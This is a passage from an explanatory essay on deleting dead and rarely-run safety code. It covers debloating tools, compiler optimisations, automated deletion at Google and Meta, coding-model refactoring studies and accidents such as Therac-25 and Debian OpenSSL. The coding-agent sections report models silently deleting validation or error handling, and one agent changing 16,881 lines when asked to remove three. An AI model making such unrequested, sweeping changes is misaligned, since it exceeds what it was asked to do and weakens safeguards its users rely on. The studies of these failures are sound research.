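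Last year's 40,000 calls to `delete_file`, none of which hit a disk fault, are therefore compatible with a fault rate of one in 13,000 calls, or three a year. The same rule works for time, with the length of the record in place of *n*. Ninety days without a demand are compatible with an average of one demand a month.

Real systems often break the assumption that trials are independent. If all 40,000 deletions went to one healthy disk, they are closer to one trial than to 40,000. Conditions also need to stay the same while the record is being kept and afterwards. Code that handles 29 February does not run for four years, then runs on every machine on the same day. The faulty quota code at Google did not run until somebody added a new kind of policy, which triggered it everywhere.

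When faults occur independently across a large fleet, the wait is short because a thousand machines accumulate three machine-years in about 26 hours. Otherwise, the wait is as long as the table shows, and few teams will wait three years to delete a function.

### The code's history

If the records don't show the code ever running, the engineer still needs to know what event its author had in mind. Version control can often show this. In Git, the most widely used system, `git blame` shows the last commit (a recorded set of changes) that changed each line. That commit may only have fixed the indentation, so `git log -S` followed by the function's name is often more useful, because it finds the commits that added or removed the name. The oldest of these may link to a bug report or an incident review. The engineer can then ask the code's owner and anyone else whose programs use it. NASA advises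 checking for other users before removing code, especially when several projects share it.

If the history shows that a clause was added to handle a problem with writing to tape, the engineer can check whether anything in the current system can still do so, which is easier than working out whether the clause can ever run. An incident report also shows that the event happened at least once, even if the logs have no record of it. It doesn't show that the event can happen again, because a later change may have removed the cause. The lack of a report is very weak evidence that the clause is dead, since the author may have foreseen the failure, and people rarely report failures that were handled correctly.

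If none of the four steps settles whether the code is dormant or dead, the safe assumption is that it is dormant. Whether it is worth keeping still depends on how much harm it prevents.

### Dead and deactivated code in aircraft

Aircraft manufacturers avoid much of this detective work by recording the purpose of code when they write it. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, engineers trace code to written requirements. The standard distinguishes two kinds of code that may never run. MathWorks, which sells tools for checking such software, quotes the definitions from the previous edition, DO-178B. *Dead code* is code that a design error has left unable to run in the aircraft and that traces to no requirement. *Deactivated code* is code that the designers deliberately left unused, or that runs only in certain configurations, for example when a hardware pin enables it. Manufacturers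 essentially have to remove dead code, but they may keep deactivated code if they can show that nothing will switch it on by accident.

The current edition, DO-178C, from 2011, is stricter about deactivated code. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for engineers at the US aviation regulator, some developers had worried only about the mechanism that kept such code off. DO-178C makes clear that the code itself must comply with the standard. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) notes that code not intended to run in any configuration may get lighter checks. DO-178C also introduces the term *extraneous code* for code that traces to no requirement, whatever the reason. `eject_tape` would be extraneous because the requirement to support tape no longer exists.

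In this scheme, a dormant error handler is ordinary active code, not dead or deactivated code. It has a requirement that specifies how the software should respond to the fault, and tests based on that requirement. How often it runs does not affect its status. This works well as long as someone has written the requirement, but most commercial software has no such requirement.

DO-178C also allows a manufacturer to cite a product's service record as evidence. Manufacturers measure that record in flight hours for software that runs continuously, and in demands for software that runs when called upon, such as landing gear control. By the second measure, the error handler in `delete_file` has no service record, because none of the 40,000 deletions has triggered it.

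### Deletion at Google and Meta

Companies with very large code bases can't investigate every function by hand. Google uses an automated system, Sensenmann, to find dead code. Norman (2023), a Google engineer, reports that it submits over 1,000 deletions a week for review and has removed nearly five per cent of the company's C++ code.

Google's build system records which programs use which libraries, so Sensenmann can treat a library that no program uses as a candidate for deletion. Google also logs every time a program runs in its data centres or on employees' workstations. If a program hasn't run for a long time, Sensenmann proposes to delete it, along with any libraries that only it used.

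Sensenmann doesn't count test runs as use, because the testing system runs every test automatically and no tested library would ever be deleted. Instead, it ties each test to the library it tests and keeps or deletes the two together. That is sensible for an abandoned library, but if Sensenmann wrongly judges a library dead, it also removes the test that might have exposed the mistake.

Meta's system, SCARF, works on a finer scale, down to single variables. It uses compiler data to build a graph of which code refers to which, and adds usage logs, such as whether a web address receives any requests. It then deletes whole groups of code that refer only to one another. An earlier version examined each item separately. Analyzing the whole graph instead increased the dead code removed from one of Meta's largest code bases by nearly half. Before deleting an item, SCARF also searches all source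 code for the item's name, which catches some calls by name that the graph misses. In five years it has deleted more than 100 million lines in over 370,000 changes.

Both systems will normally keep a handler like `log_failure`, because a function in daily use refers to it. Safety code that stands alone is at greater risk of deletion. A program for rebuilding a database after a disaster might go two years without a run, and an emergency shutdown address might never receive a request. In the logs, these look the same as abandoned products. Google keeps a blocklist for exceptions, such as programs that run where logging isn't possible, but someone has to remember to add the recovery program to it.

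The next protection is human review. Sensenmann sends each deletion to engineers with an explanation, and Norman writes that the feedback is more often negative than positive. SCARF's changes also go to engineers, and the team uses the mistakes they catch to improve the analysis. For some languages, however, Meta is confident enough to merge deletions without review. It acknowledges that incorrect deletions can reach production.

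Meta has since extended automatic approval to other kinds of change. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR, in which a language model reads a proposed change and looks for signs of safety or risk. Removing dead code counts as a sign of safety. Approved changes from bots take effect after a delay, so that a person can still reject them. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes of all kinds. Engineers reverted these a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were one fiftieth as common. The comparison favours RADAR because it selects low-risk changes. The comparison also leaves out any deleted safeguard that nobody has needed yet.

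One of RADAR's conditions shows how short the usual observation period is. Meta has an AI agent that carries out routine tasks, including dead-code removal, from preset instructions. Its changes can skip human review only if the instructions for that task have a clean record over 60 days, including no production incidents. If those instructions had caused the agent to delete one safeguard needed about once a year, there would be an 85 per cent chance that the safeguard would not be needed in those 60 days, so the record would probably still be clean.

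Source control can't restore deleted data, so Meta deletes data in stages. According to Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023), SCARF first opens a ticket with the team responsible, but doesn't wait for a reply. Later it blocks all reads and writes, so that any program still using the data fails before the data is gone. It deletes the data after a further wait, and many systems have backups even then. Engineers elsewhere call switching something off and waiting for complaints a scream test. This suits dormant code too, but only if the wait is long enough. A job that reads the data once a year, at a random time, has an eight per cent chance of running during a 30-day block.

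### Three branches

The code below contains three branches that a year of usage records might show as never having run.

```python
# A retired feature flag
if flag("new_remover"):            # on for everyone since January
    remove(path)
else:
    old_remove(path)

# A disk-full handler
try:
    save(report)
except DiskFull:
    delete_temporary_files()
    save(report)

# A check that repeats a type declaration
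def set_retries(count: int):
    if not isinstance(count, int):
        raise TypeError(count)
```

The call to `old_remove` is dormant as long as somebody can turn the flag off. Static analysis can't prove that the call is dead, because the flag's value is stored outside the program. The delivery company DoorDash opens a clean-up ticket for a flag if nobody has modified it for 90 days, the code still refers to it, nobody has retired it and it isn't on an exclusion list. An emergency switch like Google's red button could easily meet the first three conditions, so it should be on the exclusion list. If the owner confirms that `new_remover` was only for the launch, the team can retire it by replacing `flag("new_remover")` with `True`. The `else` branch is then provably dead, and they can delete it.

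The disk-full handler is dormant. The operating system can refuse a write at any time for lack of space, so the branch is reachable. A year without a run is weak evidence that it will stay idle, because that inference assumes stable conditions and disks fill up gradually. An engineer can confirm that it's reachable in minutes by running the program on a tiny disk. The test may also show that the handler doesn't work, for instance because there are no temporary files to delete.

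The type check is dormant, even though the declaration `count: int` already calls for a whole number, because Python doesn't enforce such declarations when a program runs. A value read from a settings file as the text "3" would still reach the check. A separate type checker can catch many such mistakes in advance, but only in the code it analyses. In a language such as Rust, the compiler rejects any call that passes text where the function expects a number, so the same check would be dead and safe to delete. Enforcing the `int` declaration wouldn't make a check for negative values redundant, because −5 is a valid `int`.

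## What automatic tools and coding models remove

Few engineers have time to check every function's structure, tests, usage records and history before they simplify a program, so they leave many of the decisions to software. Debloaters decide mostly by running tests, compilers by logical deduction, and coding models from the text of the code and any other information in the prompt. All of them can delete safety code that a program needs, and test-driven debloaters do so routinely.

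### How a debloater decides

Debloating removes code that a user doesn't need, so that attackers can't exploit it. Someone who uses a compression program only to unpack files, for example, doesn't need the code that packs them. But the packing code isn't dead, because other people use it, so the user has to tell the tool what to keep. Alhanahnah, Boshmaf and Gehani (2024), in *Sok*, reviewed 48 publications on debloating and found that users do this with a set of tests, a configuration such as a fixed command line, or annotations in the program.

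Tools that rely on tests typically run some version of this loop:

```python
def debloat(program, tests):
    for part in parts_of(program):
        smaller = program.without(part)
        if compiles(smaller) and passes(smaller, tests):
            program = smaller          # the part stays out
    return program
```

Real tools try deleting large pieces first, then smaller ones, and repeat until no further deletion passes the tests. One of them, Chisel, also uses machine learning to pick promising deletions. In effect, this is Musk's "delete, then restore" at high speed, with tests instead of user complaints.

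Suppose the only test for `delete_file` deletes one ordinary file and checks that it has gone. Without the guard, the file still goes, so the guard stays out. The same happens with the fallback, the tape clause and the error handler, which leaves this:

```python
def delete_file(path):
    remove(path)
```

The new version passes the test. To save the guard and the error handler, somebody would have to add tests that trigger them.

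Other debloaters use coverage data to remove code the tests didn't execute. Such a tool might keep the guard's condition, which runs on every call, but remove the `raise` beneath it. The function would then detect a dangerous path and delete the file anyway.

### Eleven programs cut by hand

Researchers have usually judged debloaters by running tests on the result, which is close to circular when the debloater also used tests to choose what to delete. Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, made their own reference versions instead. They took 11 programs, including the Unix commands `mkdir`, `rm` and `sort` and the web server nginx, and chose one use for each, such as creating a directory with given permissions. Two of the researchers independently cut each program down to the code needed for that use, including its critical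 error handling. Their agreement averaged about 0.93, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The reference versions kept between 36 and 92 per cent of the original lines.

Let *O* be the set of lines in the original program, *G* the lines in the hand-cut version and *D* the lines in the debloater's version. The two error rates are:

- False removal = |G − D| / |G| × 100, the percentage of needed lines that the tool deleted.
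- False retention = |D − G| / |O − G| × 100, the percentage of unneeded lines that it left in.

A careful person would keep six of the seven lines in `delete_file`, all except `eject_tape`. The loop above kept only one of those six, so its false removal rate is five out of six, or 83 per cent, and its false retention rate is zero. The results for real programs were almost as bad.

| Tool | How it decides | Unit counted | Average false removal | Average false retention |
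|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | Deletes and tests | Lines | 71% | 9% |
| Chisel | Deletes and tests | Lines | 73% | 10% |
| Cov | Test coverage | Lines | 55% | 24% |
| CovA | Test coverage and static analysis | Lines | 29% | 57% |
| LMCAS | Static analysis | Functions | 5% | 85% |
| Trimmer | Static analysis | Functions | 6% | 66% |
| OCCAM | Static analysis | Functions | 0% | 80% |

The researchers tested an eighth tool, Razor, and examined its output by hand. Razor works on compiled programs, which they couldn't reliably match to the source code. The averages exclude runs that timed out or produced code that wouldn't compile. Cov's version of nginx, for example, had 1,489 compiler errors.

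Blade's version of `mkdir` is one of the worst cases. The version cut by hand keeps 2,967 of the original 5,673 lines. Blade deleted 90 per cent of those needed lines, about 2,700, and kept four per cent of the unneeded ones, which left roughly 400 lines in total. The needed lines include every kind of code, not only safety code.

The static tools make the opposite error and remove too little. LMCAS treats the command line that a program will run with as fixed, and removes the branches that can't run under it. A fixed command line doesn't rule out a full disk, so the code that handles a full disk stays. But LMCAS also keeps a lot of unneeded code, and in five of the programs it removed none of the functions that it should have.

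The figures for lines and functions aren't directly comparable. A function counts as kept even if a tool has cut a check from inside it, so function counts can miss the deletion of safety checks. But Bilal and colleagues also compared the code by hand and found that the static tools generally avoided the faults seen in the other tools. The `date` command was an exception to the low removal rates. LMCAS deleted 48 per cent of the functions that `date` needed, and Trimmer deleted 37 per cent.

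### An error message, an infinite loop and a deleted folder

In `mkdir`, Cov deleted the lines that print "cannot create directory" when the operating system fails to create one, a message no test had triggered. Bilal and colleagues argue that more tests wouldn't solve this, because such code runs only when something in the environment fails, and existing tests vary the input but never the environment.

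A test can reach some rarely triggered code by changing the environment, for instance by running the program on a tiny disk. The deleted `mkdir` message may not even need a special environment. It reports error number 17, which on Linux means that the file already exists, so a test that created the same directory twice would probably have reached it. But somebody has to think of that test, and a person who can list every failure worth testing already knows most of what the debloater was supposed to work out.

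The `uniq` command removes repeated lines from a file. If a user names too many files, it normally prints an error and stops. Blade, Chisel and Razor all deleted this check. Without it, the program ran code that was never meant for that situation and entered an infinite loop. Razor's programs stop when they reach missing code, whereas those of Blade and Chisel keep running.

On Unix, every directory contains an entry called `.` that refers to the directory itself and one called `..` that refers to its parent. When `rm` deletes a directory and its contents, a guard makes it skip both entries. Without the guard, `rm` would follow `..` and delete files outside that directory. The debloating tool Blade removed the guard and ran the tests to see whether anything broke. During the tests, `rm` deleted `/bin`, which holds basic system commands, and the debloating run crashed.

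Bilal and colleagues use this case to argue that passing tests can't show that a guard is safe to remove. They are right, but the guard in `rm` was not dormant. It operates in every directory the command searches, so a test was bound to reveal its removal, but only by causing the damage the guard prevents. The experiment ran in a container, which is isolated and easy to replace. Anyone who lets a tool or an agent try out deletions in code that can destroy something should use one too.

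Even far more testing would have missed some deletions. Blade removed the locks that stop two threads of `sort` from changing the same queue at once. A program without them can run correctly for a long time and then fail under heavy load. Chisel removed the lines that set the initial values of the safety options in `rm`, including whether it asks before deleting.

Code that a tool leaves in but breaks can also do harm. CovA cut `gzip` down to decompressing files but left part of the compression code behind. When the researchers tried to compress a file with that version, it deleted the original without producing a compressed copy. Removing all of the compression code, or none of it, would have been safer.

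An earlier comparison suggests that these results are not limited to the 11 programs. In *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023) tried ten tools on 20 programs. For programs of medium or high complexity, only 22 per cent of attempts produced a usable result. They then compared how the original and debloated versions handled the same generated inputs. Across all programs, only 13 per cent of attempts produced a version that was both correct and robust.

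Brown and colleagues also found that debloating typically didn't significantly improve speed or security, by their measures. That weakens the main reason for accepting the risk. Smaller programs may well be safer on average, but some of them were designed to be small, so cutting a large program down with these tools may not make it safer.

### Checks that compilers delete

Compilers are also very good at removing dead code. They do it by deduction, so they don't treat a rare event as impossible just because no test has triggered it. In C and C++, however, they deduce from the assumption that undefined behavior never occurs, which programmers often overlook.

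The rules of these languages leave the result of certain operations undefined. One is reading through a null pointer, a pointer that doesn't refer to any object. The compiler may assume that a program never does this. A network driver in the Linux kernel once contained code like the following, where `tun` is a pointer to a network device:

```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;     // reads through tun
if (!tun)                      // guard: is tun null?
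    return POLLERR;
```

The first line reads through `tun`, which is undefined behavior if `tun` is null. The compiler may therefore assume that `tun` isn't null, which means the guard's condition is always false and its `return` can never run. It deletes the guard as dead code. On some machines, attackers could then make the read from a null `tun` succeed and take control of the system. The kernel's developers fixed the mistake by moving the check above the read, and they also told the compiler to stop deleting such checks.

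C compilers can also delete checks for integer overflow, the cause of HBase's "Will never happen" error. HBase is written in Java, which defines the result of an overflow, so a check for it can work. In C, overflow of an ordinary signed integer is undefined, so a compiler may assume that `timestamp + 1` is always larger than `timestamp` and delete any code that checks whether it is. Comparing `timestamp` with the largest possible value before adding one avoids this problem.

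Such a guard is easy to see in the source code, and it may work in a test, because programmers often test with optimisation switched off. Only a test of the optimised program that users will run can show that the guard has gone.

### Coding models asked to simplify

Coding agents now do a good deal of refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 26 per cent of the agent commits it studied in open-source Java projects were explicitly meant as refactoring. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer, Steinberger, who spends about a fifth of his time on refactoring and has agents do all of it, including removing dead code.

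Coding models can also change what a program does when they rewrite it. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to simplify short Python programs or make them faster. The prompt told the models to return the program unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely. The researchers then ran each original and its new version on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Depending on the model, between 19 and 35 per cent of the new versions gave a different result for at least one input. The rate was about 26 per cent for both simplification and optimisation.

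Of the 933 versions that behaved differently, 202 (more than a fifth) passed all the existing tests, so a team that relied on those tests alone would have accepted these faulty versions. The best model was GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But the programs were short and self-contained, with little error handling to remove.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, studied how repeated revisions affect the security of code. They wrote 24 programming tasks in Python and Java, each a single file with working defences and its own tests. A model then revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of prompt, which asked for new features, better speed, stronger security or vaguer improvements. This gave 96 chains of revisions per model. Semgrep, which scans source code for known dangerous patterns, found more vulnerabilities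 at the end than at the start in 43.7 per cent of GPT-4o's chains. The share was 28.6 per cent even when the prompts asked for stronger security.

Those figures don't measure deletion, because new features can add vulnerabilities without removing any defence. A second experiment, which used the small model GPT-5-Nano, comes closer. It compared several *acceptance gates*, the rules an automated process uses to keep or reject a change. The researchers counted serious vulnerabilities with Semgrep and used another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to look for security problems a scanner would miss, such as absent checks or weakened error handling. They call an increase in these problems *latent degradation*.

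| Acceptance gate | Chains with more serious vulnerabilities | Chains with latent degradation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Tests must pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Scanner must find nothing new | 0% | 20.8% |
| Both | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full framework, including anchors | 0% | 2.1% |

The scanner gate reduced the scanner's own count to zero but did not reduce latent degradation, because a scanner has rules for dangerous code that is present but few for protective code that is missing. In one example, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function called `validate_user_input`. The scanner found nothing wrong because the program still passed values to its database in a safe form. In another, the model was asked to improve performance and replaced specific error handling with an empty `except` block. This is close to the fault in HBase's region-splitting code, though here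 an optimisation introduced it.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the scanner made matters worse, since latent degradation rose from 12.5 to 20.8 per cent. They suggest that the model may have treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger changes. The evidence for this is weak. The rise was from 12 to 20 chains out of 96, which could easily be chance, and the amount of changed code was almost the same, at 71,348 lines with the scanner and 71,998 without it. The safer conclusion is that neither tests nor a scanner visibly protected against this kind of loss.

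The last row of the table describes a framework that searches for protective code before each revision and marks it as an *anchor*. It checks for function names that begin with prefixes such as `validate_` or `sanitize_`, and for statements such as those that raise a permission error. It also traces the route from user input to risky operations like database commands, and marks functions on that route that can stop the input. If a revision removes an important anchor, the framework rejects the revision and returns the reason to the model. It would mark the guard in `delete_file` because the guard raises `PermissionError`, but it might miss the call to `log_failure`, since nothing in the call's name or form identifies it as a defence.

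Latent degradation fell to 2.1 per cent, or two chains in 96, which is too large a drop to be explained by chance. The drop can't all be attributed to the anchors, because the framework also runs the tests and the scanner, limits the size of each change, and feeds earlier failures back to the model. But the model completed only 77 per cent of the revisions, compared with all of them when there was no gate. Some of the rejected changes may have been good simplifications, since an anchor protects a check whether or not it is still needed.

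The results also call for caution because the 24 tasks are small single files and both models behind the main results are weak by current standards. The measure of latent degradation depends on a model's judgement, and the researchers confirmed only the example cases by hand. The reviewing model also checked for much the same things that the anchors protect, which favours the framework. The ranking of the gates is more trustworthy than the percentages.

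### What newer models keep

Newer models keep most error handling, but not all of it. In *REFINE*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) gave 450 Java files to each of three such models and asked them to fix problems that a code checker had found, such as overlong methods. An automatic comparison found the error-handling constructs intact in 96.2 per cent of the files from Claude Opus 4.8, 95.8 per cent from GPT-5.5 and 92.4 per cent from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all three models, 70 of the 1,350 results, or about 5 per cent, failed this comparison.

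The comparison was based only on the text of the code. Nobody ran the new versions, so some of the 70 changes may have been harmless, and some handlers that passed may no longer work. Gemini shortened the files the most, by an average of 40 lines, compared with 12 for Claude and five for GPT-5.5, and it also lost the most error handling. This suggests that models that cut more code also lose more error handling, but three models are too few to establish that.

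Waseem and colleagues also report that critical assertions (statements that stop a program when something supposedly impossible happens) survived in only 57.1 per cent of files. This figure is hard to take at face value, because all three models scored exactly 257 out of 450 despite editing the files in very different ways. The identical scores suggest a quirk of the files or the checker more than a habit of the models.

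### Removing log messages

A log message is often the only lasting trace of a failure, but too many messages bury the important ones and cost money to store. Developers therefore delete some, and choosing which ones is a small version of the general problem. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*, examined 735 real cases of log removal in open-source projects. The most common reason was simplification or refactoring (31 per cent), and in another 12 per cent of cases developers were redesigning the error handling.

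The researchers turned 387 of the cases into tasks and gave them to eight combinations of coding agent and model. Each agent received the source file and a description of the change's purpose. From the description, the agent could tell that some logging had to be removed, but not which lines or how many. Depending on the combination, 95.6 to 100 per cent of the results were valid code, but only 11.1 to 19.6 per cent removed the same logging as the developers had and left unrelated code alone. In half to two thirds of the tasks, the agent removed logging that the developers had kept.

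These figures measure agreement with the developers rather than correctness. The instructions were vague, and two competent engineers might disagree about which messages are noise. An output counted as valid if a language checker could parse it, which is an even weaker requirement than passing tests. The extra removals still matter, because a team that asks an agent to tidy its logs probably won't notice a missing message until it has to investigate a failure.

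Agents did much better when the researchers gave them the commit message and any discussion among the developers. Agreement doubled from 11.1 to 22.2 per cent for the weakest combination, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and rose from 19.6 to 28.2 per cent for the strongest, OpenHands with Gemini 3.7 Flash. In real projects, the discussion about a deletion may not exist yet when the agent starts work, so the gain may be smaller. But the result fits the earlier point that the reason for a piece of code is often recorded outside the code.

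In one case, a program logged a warning whenever it couldn't find a certain security component. The developers deleted the warning because, as they explained in their discussion, the component is normally absent on ordinary Java installations. They kept the messages about other components. Claude Code worked without that discussion, and the source file alone doesn't show which absences are normal. It left the warning in place and deleted logging from nearby version checks instead.

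Agents performed worst when they had to replace a log message with something else, such as an error that stops the operation, matching the developers in only 5.9 per cent of those tasks. Many of the silent handlers in HBase and similar systems need this repair, so asking an agent to "clean up the logging" in an error handler is riskier than it seems.

### "Scenarios that can't happen"

Coding models can also produce too much code. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed to remove three lines of dead code but changed 16,881 lines across 89 files. In another project, an agent only needed to lengthen a timeout in an unreliable test, but it added so much else that a reviewer objected that "defensive coding is not required in test code". These are extreme cases. In a sample of patches from older models, agents added unrequested refactoring to 21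 per cent of their fixes, compared with 37 per cent for human developers.

Anthropic offers a sample instruction against handling "scenarios that can't happen" to curb overengineering by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which it says tend to create extra files, add needless abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody requested. Both models have had several successors, and the same guide tells developers to treat advice that names a model as measured on that model and to test it before using it with another.

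The instruction has merit, because a model that wraps every operation in a handler just in case produces code that is harder to read. Those handlers may also hide errors that should be visible, as the empty handlers Aspirator found can do.

The standard is also about writing new code, not deleting old code. The same instruction includes a line that a bug fix "doesn't need surrounding code cleaned up", which should protect existing handlers from being removed during unrelated work. The danger comes when a developer applies the standard to a clean-up. A rule against adding checks for events that can't happen then becomes a rule for removing such checks, and the model has to decide which events can't happen.

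Anthropic instructs the model to trust internal code and framework guarantees, and to validate data only where it enters the system, such as from user input or external services. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but several of the failures described earlier began in the parts the model is told to trust: the blank fields in Google's quota policy, ZooKeeper's new error and HBase's "impossible" time range.

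In each case, a programmer reading the code could reasonably have called the event impossible. A model reading the same code could make the same mistake, and it usually can't see the usage records, the incident reports or next year's version of the library. Similarly, if another function in the program supplies the path to `delete_file`, the guard looks like distrust of internal code. But that function may have received the path from a user, or from a language model that was choosing which file to delete.

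A better instruction would require the model, before it leaves out or removes a check, to state what makes the event impossible, such as a type that the compiler enforces or an earlier check on every path to that point. If it can't, it should treat the event as rare and keep the check. This rule would remove the tape clause in `delete_file` and keep the error handler. A reviewer could also check one specific statement instead of the model's overall judgment of the code. This wording is only a suggestion and needs testing on a team's own model, as Anthropic recommends for its version.

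## Accidents from safety code removed and safety code kept

Official inquiries and companies' own incident reports trace several accidents to decisions made years earlier. In some cases engineers had removed or left out a protection, and in others they had kept code that later caused damage, the outcome minimalists warn about.

### The Therac-25's missing interlocks

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with an electron beam for shallow tumours or X-rays for deeper ones. AECL and a French company had built its predecessor, the Therac-20, around an older machine that worked without a computer. The Therac-20 therefore kept the usual hardware *interlocks*, circuits and mechanical devices that block the beam when the settings are unsafe. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of them and relied more on software. Leveson and Turner (1993)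 write in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that this was becoming common, as companies decided that hardware backups weren't worth the expense or trusted software more.

The evidence for the decision was poor. AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983, a few months after it went on sale. The company assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

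Clinics used the machine for about two years before the first known overdose, in June 1985. By January 1987 there had been six known overdoses across a total of eleven machines, and several patients had died. A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients before its first accident, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected the mistake. But the software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it missed changes she made in that time. One part of the program used the settings for X-rays while another moved the equipment into position for electrons, and nothing checked that the two agreed.

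The patient was due to receive 180 rads. According to Leveson and Turner, later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, while the screen showed an underdose. He died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault, and one reportedly said it could not overdose a patient. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, another patient received a fatal overdose in the same way.

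The Therac-20's software had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped on a Therac-20 up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, then stopped for months. This seemed to be only a nuisance until a physicist there worked out the cause after the Tyler accidents. The students corrected their typing in unusual ways, some of which triggered the fault, and the protective circuits kept the beam off.

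The Therac-20's hardware interlocks regularly had to act, but nobody had recognised these events as demands on a safety system. An engineer who looked for injuries on the machine would have found none, and might have concluded that its software would be safe without the interlocks. Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that reused software is safe because people have already used it extensively.

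They also warn against blaming a single cause. AECL repeatedly told hospitals that overdoses were impossible, and a hardware interlock would not have corrected that. But the same fault that killed people on the Therac-25 blew fuses on the Therac-20, which makes the comparison between the two machines unusually direct. AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987 and added hardware safeguards against software errors. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written three decades after the accidents, that software often controls the remaining hardware backups, so they may no longer be independent of it.

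### Two lines deleted from OpenSSL

Many programs use the OpenSSL library for encryption. An encryption key is only as hard to guess as the random numbers behind it, so OpenSSL mixes unpredictable data into a store called the *entropy pool*. In 2006, users of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, found that the memory checker Valgrind issued warnings about this code. It was reading memory that no program had yet filled. The warnings led to two almost identical lines, simplified here in Python:

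```python
def rand_add(data):            # supplies fresh random data
    pool.mix(data)             # deleted

def rand_bytes(buffer):        # returns random bytes
    pool.mix(buffer)           # deleted
    pool.mix(process_id)       # kept
    buffer.fill(pool.output())
```

The warnings were a problem because they buried any that pointed to genuine errors. Debian's maintainer proposed removing both lines, but wrote to an OpenSSL mailing list that he had no idea how this would affect the random numbers. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) reproduces the replies. An OpenSSL developer wrote, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." Someone else reported that the warnings disappeared when he used an existing setting that disabled the line in `rand_bytes`.

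That line was safe to delete, since it only mixed in whatever the caller's memory contained. But Edge (2008) explains in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* that deleting the line in `rand_add` stopped OpenSSL from adding any fresh randomness to the pool. Only the process ID, a number that Linux gives to each running program, still varied. According to the Debian Wiki, this left 32,767 possible streams of random numbers for each type of computer, so an attacker could work out every possible key in advance.

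The weak keys date from 17 September 2006, and Debian announced the problem on 13 May 2008, almost 20 months later. A usage counter would not have prevented the mistake, because the deleted line ran all the time. An ordinary test of randomness would not have prevented it either. Cox points out that each stream still looked perfectly random on its own, but two people could easily get the same one. He couldn't think of a plausible test that would have caught the problem.

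Comparing keys from different machines might have exposed the flaw. If every process ID is equally likely, there is an even chance of a duplicate among about 213 keys of the same kind. Making the keys one after another on a single machine would not have exposed it, because Linux normally assigns process IDs in sequence. Cox also notes that mixing in the process ID helped to hide the damage. Without it, the output would have been the same every time, and somebody would probably have noticed much sooner.

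Debian could easily restore the line, but that did not fix the keys already generated without it. People had copied those keys to servers that had never run Debian, and anyone with the list of possible keys could try to log in there. Debian suspended key-based logins on its own machines and reset every password, in case attackers had already decrypted some of the traffic.

The maintainer had done roughly what Chesterton recommends. He admitted he didn't know what the code was for and asked people who should have known, but the answer was wrong. Cox suspects the developers who replied never looked at the code, and accepts that they may have thought the change was only for debugging. The maintainer hadn't named the functions that contained the two lines. Edge (2008), in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, writes that it probably wasn't clear he was asking on Debian's behalf. Edge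 argues that he should have submitted the actual change to OpenSSL, where it would very probably have failed review.

### Services switched off at Twitter

The evidence about Twitter's cuts in late 2022 is much weaker. On 14 November, Elon Musk, who had recently bought the company, announced that Twitter was turning off "microservices" he considered bloat, and said that fewer than 20 per cent of its microservices were needed for it to work. The same day, some users reported that login codes sent by text message were not arriving, which could lock them out of their accounts. Commentators inferred that Twitter had switched off a service that the codes depended on. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly the timing, and Twitter had also just dismissed about half its staff, which could have contributed to the failure.

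Even if the inference is right, this was a favourable case for "delete, then restore", because people log in all day and soon complain when a login code doesn't arrive.

### An unused trading function at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The details come from the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

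Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The router's Power Peg function counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code, which disabled Power Peg's stopping check, and didn't retest the function.

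In July 2012, Knight began replacing Power Peg with new code and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and no procedure required a colleague to check the work. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server, which ran Power Peg without the check that was meant to stop it. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades.

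Reversing a change is usually safe, but it made Knight's accident worse. Engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, but incoming orders still carried the setting, so those servers began running Power Peg as well.

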